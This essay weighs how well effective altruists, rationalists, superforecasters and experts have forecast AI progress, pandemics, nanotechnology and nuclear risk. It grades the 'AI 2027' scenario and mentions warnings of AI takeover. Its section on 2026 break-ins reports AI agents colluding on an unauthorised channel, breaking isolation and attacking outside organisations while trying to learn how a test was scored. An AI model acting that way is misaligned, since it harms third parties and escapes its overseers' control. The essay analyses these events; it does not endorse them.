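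The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, where they turned out to be more accurate, though different specialists answered the questions on each subject.

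Participants outperformed educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the typical participant did worse than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and always predicting no change does well on those. That rule would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened, even if the risk were high.

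### Were the more worried people more accurate?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

This result could hide a modest relationship. Even with all 169 participants included, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of a person's skill, which makes any true correlation look smaller than it is. In addition, the score combines questions about AI, hydrogen and bioweapons, while the dispute is mostly about AI. On the AI questions alone, the experts, who gave higher risks, did better, though that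 compares two groups and not the individuals within them.

It also isn't quite a comparison of effective altruists with everyone else. The institute could check whether the experts who had been to an effective altruism meetup made more accurate forecasts than the other experts. This would be the most direct test available from the tournament, but with groups of a few dozen, only a large difference would show up.

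Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress in other contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, describes a series of forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, tracked between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy pooled the questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI and found no sign that the crowd overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress. So some skilled forecasters got the pace about right, and not all of them were insiders alarmed about AI.

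Epoch AI's newer survey, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, covers only the worried side. It grades forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The forecasters were mostly junior, and most worked in or studied AI. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
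|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
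| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts of test scores. The forecasters guessed too low on five of the seven rows, though only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, which counts against the common sceptical view that worried people always think AI is about to leap ahead. They guessed too high on public alarm, where the median forecaster expected a fivefold rise and the actual rise was much smaller.

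Their uncertainty was reasonable on the benchmarks, but not on revenue. Some forecasters gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, compared with only 58% on revenue.

We can't tell from the survey whether worry made people's forecasts more accurate, because hardly any unworried people took part. Epoch AI compared people who expected such machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. Those who expected them later forecast the benchmarks slightly better, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about two times in five (p = 0.39).

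### COVID-19, nanotechnology and nuclear war

Members of both communities often say they saw COVID-19 coming. On 27 January 2020, when the official death toll was around a hundred, Matthew Barnett posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that members should take the chance of a severe pandemic seriously. Some commenters disputed how bad it would get. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, reported that he had bet against the stock market in February and made a lot of money when it fell. The best-known rationalist warning was Jacob Falkovich's essay *Seeing the Smoke*, published on 27 February, in which he argued that people were failing to prepare because nobody around them was preparing.

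Some experts and officials had warned about the virus before Falkovich's essay appeared on 27 February. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, and Luciana Borio, a former White House official, called for action against an American epidemic in the Wall Street Journal on 28 January. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency two days later. In mid-February the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought a pandemic likely, and expected one to infect 40–70% of people. On 25 February a senior official at America's Centers for Disease Control told the public to expect serious disruption to everyday life.

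So the early members were about level with the specialists who were paying attention, and well ahead of most newspapers and politicians and some very good forecasters. Scott Alexander's April 2020 essay *A Failure, but Not of Prediction* notes that on 20 February superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 Covid cases a month later. The count passed 200,000 a couple of days before the month was up.

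I'd call that a real success, but we don't know how many members saw the danger early. The evidence comes from perhaps a few dozen people who wrote down their views, and nobody seems to have surveyed ordinary members in February 2020 about what they expected. The virus was also already spreading, and pandemics have happened before. Noticing one early takes attention and a willingness to look silly, but estimating the chance of something that has never happened takes other skills as well.

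Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast was wrong. Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's record in a 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Until at least 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he argued that machines able to build things atom by atom would probably arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and would by default kill everyone. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a substantial part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, since a friendly superintelligence seemed the only defence. He adds that Yudkowsky also thought his own small team might build one by about 2010.

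Yudkowsky was one young man writing before either community existed, and he has since disowned much of what he wrote in those years. But others worried about nanotechnology too. Eric Drexler had described runaway self-copying machines in 1986, and Bill Joy's warning in Wired in 2000 reached a wide audience. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that Drexler's machines couldn't work. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford, the median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons by 2100, the same as for superintelligent AI. Ord's table of risks twelve years later didn't list nanotechnology separately.

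Yudkowsky's forecast failed when its deadline passed. The 5% estimate can't fail for decades. People in these circles once found a detailed argument about an untested technology convincing, gave it a near date, and were wrong. That is a reason to distrust their dates for AI, but it doesn't mean they are wrong about AI, which, unlike atomically precise factories, exists and keeps improving.

Nuclear war is the hardest case to score because members disagreed so much. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with close ties to effective altruism that included Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, estimated that a Londoner had about a 24-in-a-million chance of dying in a nuclear attack over the next month. J. Peter Scoblic, a specialist in nuclear strategy, was more worried than the effective altruists and thought the figure should be roughly ten times higher.

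In October 2022 the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to work on existential risks, wrote on LessWrong that there was a one-in-six chance of an imminent global nuclear war. Most forecasters' estimates were far lower, but officials were worried too. President Biden spoke that week of the prospect of "Armageddon", and Bob Woodward's 2024 book *War* describes an American intelligence assessment of a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if Ukraine trapped its forces around Kherson.

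No such war came. But a person who says one in six expects peace five times out of six. Compared with someone who said 1%, the outcome favours the calmer forecaster only by

$$\frac{0.99}{0.833} \approx 1.2$$

to one. We'd need many forecasts like Tegmark's, from him or from people like him, before we could say with any confidence that they run too high.

### The forecasts that people remember

When thousands of people make forecasts, some will always turn out to be right by luck. Suppose that 500 people each publish ten forecasts, and every forecast has a 10% chance of coming true by luck. About six of the 500 will get four or more right. Their friends will link to those successful forecasts for years, and an outsider who reads only the linked posts will think these six people are unusually good forecasters.

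Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* is the favourite example of an accurate forecast. Scott Alexander, who later worked with him, jokes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got everything right, then lists exceptions. America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but Kokotajlo had predicted mid-2024. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected. The rise in AI propaganda that he predicted didn't come.

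The post made many specific claims about a subject that hardly anyone else was forecasting in such detail, and luck is a poor explanation for most of its successes. But we are discussing it because it did well. *2025 in AI predictions* helps correct for this selection by grading a long list of people's forecasts, whether or not anyone remembers them. It rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false, along with many other predictions. One man gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, during the year. Another offered to bet up to $100,000 on a system that could prove theorems as well as he could.

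A list of failed forecasts can be selective too. Garfinkel chose his examples because he thought people deferred to Yudkowsky too much, and several readers objected that he had left out the successes. Lists of doomsdays that never arrived also leave out the warnings that proved correct.

We can avoid this problem by choosing a forecaster before the results are known. Kokotajlo's second long forecast is a better test than his first, because people had already chosen him as a forecaster to watch by the time he published it.

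### Grading "AI 2027"

That second forecast was "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It is a story with dates, in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and have a superintelligence by the end of that year. It was less clearly a prediction than its title suggests. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, so it is fair to grade the pace even if some details don't come true.

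The authors graded it themselves in February 2026. On the quantities that could be measured, progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). If that ratio held, an event that the story placed 32 months after publication, in December 2027, would take

$$\frac{32}{0.65} \approx 49$$

months and arrive in about May 2029. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the authors moved their forecast for human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032. The ratio needn't hold, though. The story has AI speeding up its own development, so most of the progress comes near the end, and a small delay early on could turn into a short one or a very long one.

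The individual grades also varied widely around the 65% average. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors said that the companies' revenue had grown faster than the scenario predicted, while their valuations were about as predicted. The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up programmers. He attributes that mostly to a change in his and his co-authors' estimate of how much AI was helping to begin with, and only slightly to slower improvement.

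Naam, an independent critic, is harsher. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about their own employees' use of AI. Naam tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. On OpenAI's real research work, that length grew much more slowly between June and October than "AI 2027" or the usual extrapolations from tests would imply, and he thinks the gap is widening. Test makers prefer tidy tasks that a computer can mark, which are rare in real work. Naam also calls the people he criticizes honest and, in many cases, stunningly accurate.

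Progress has been slower than the story predicted by its writers' own count, and much slower by Naam's. The story was still closer than many of its critics would have been. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a 2.3% chance to a mathematical result that AI achieved in 2025, and Pinker was wrong more than once about what language models would never be able to do. I think people near these communities have best anticipated the speed of AI since 2021, though they tend to expect developments sooner than they happen.

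Their dates keep moving, however. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward again in the autumn of 2026, after a new report from METR. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, warned that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He writes that what happens next matters, not past predictive failures. But outsiders can't see what happens next, and past failures are among the few things they can use to decide how far to trust people who claim to see it. Christiano's warning at least has a short deadline. If he or anyone else gives it a high probability and 2027 passes without an AI takeover, that will count against them in a way that the last four years don't.

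### The break-ins of 2026

People worried about AI have also forecast how AI systems will behave, mostly without giving dates. Their main forecast is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals will pursue similar subgoals, such as acquiring resources. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, their behaviour looked a good deal like this.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the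 attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

There were other cases. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* was still listing new hacking incidents.

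These events confirmed several specific warnings. Isolation failed, the agents did harm without seeking power, copies of a system worked together without permission, and the company responsible didn't notice in time. In "AI 2027", a safety team finds in early 2027 that its model might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it ever escaped. The July agents did only part of this, but about six months earlier.

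Sceptics can fairly reply that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so the agents took an assigned task too far rather than coming up with the idea of hacking themselves. People stopped the agents once they found out, much as the third of Field's experts who think we can always switch off a misbehaving AI would have predicted. Nobody died, and we have no evidence that the agents would have gone on to seek lasting power.

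People who think extinction unlikely had no reason to rule out accidents like these. Weeks before the break-in, most superforecasters on the 2026 panel had called a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050 more likely than not. The incidents are stronger evidence against people who thought AI systems would simply do as they were told. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a list of forecasts that a sceptic registered so that readers could hold him to them, begins with the prediction that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027. He deserves credit for writing it down, but many people would say that it has already failed. He could reply that 700 misbehaving programs are not what he meant by "particularly scary".

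### From capabilities to harm

Most of the worried side's successful forecasts have been about what AI can do, and skill at predicting that may not carry over to predicting whether AI will cause extinction. To succeed, an attack would need a capable model, someone or something that wants to attack, a way past the defences, and a failure to respond. A forecaster who studies benchmarks may know little about police work, hospitals or how governments behave after a scare.

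AI propaganda is the clearest example. Kokotajlo was right that language models would write fluently and cheaply. He also expected, naturally enough, that they would produce a great deal of effective propaganda, but they haven't, or at least not on the scale he expected. Second Thoughts quotes a co-author of "AI 2027" acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". Perhaps people already had more propaganda than they could read, or had learnt to ignore it.

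But some forecasts were wrong in the other direction. Epoch AI's forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and the company did raise it. Many of them had doubted that a model could help a novice much. They did better on cybersecurity and on models acting independently, where they gave 60% and 65% chances to increases that then happened. All these ratings are a company's judgements about what its models could help someone do, so they don't measure how many people have been harmed.

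Forecasts about whether AI systems share our goals are harder to grade than forecasts about capabilities, which benchmark scores settle within months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade a claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong. A system that behaves well this year might be safe, or it might not yet have been in a situation where it would misbehave.

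The record on capabilities still matters for part of the dispute, because the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk this century rested partly on the belief that human-level AI was a long way off, and they have consistently underestimated how fast AI would advance. If they came to distrust their timing, I'd expect them to raise those estimates, as they did when the tournament's organisers told them to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Even then, their estimate was a sixth of the experts', and we can't tell from anything that has happened since 2022 which group's estimate is better.

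The next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.
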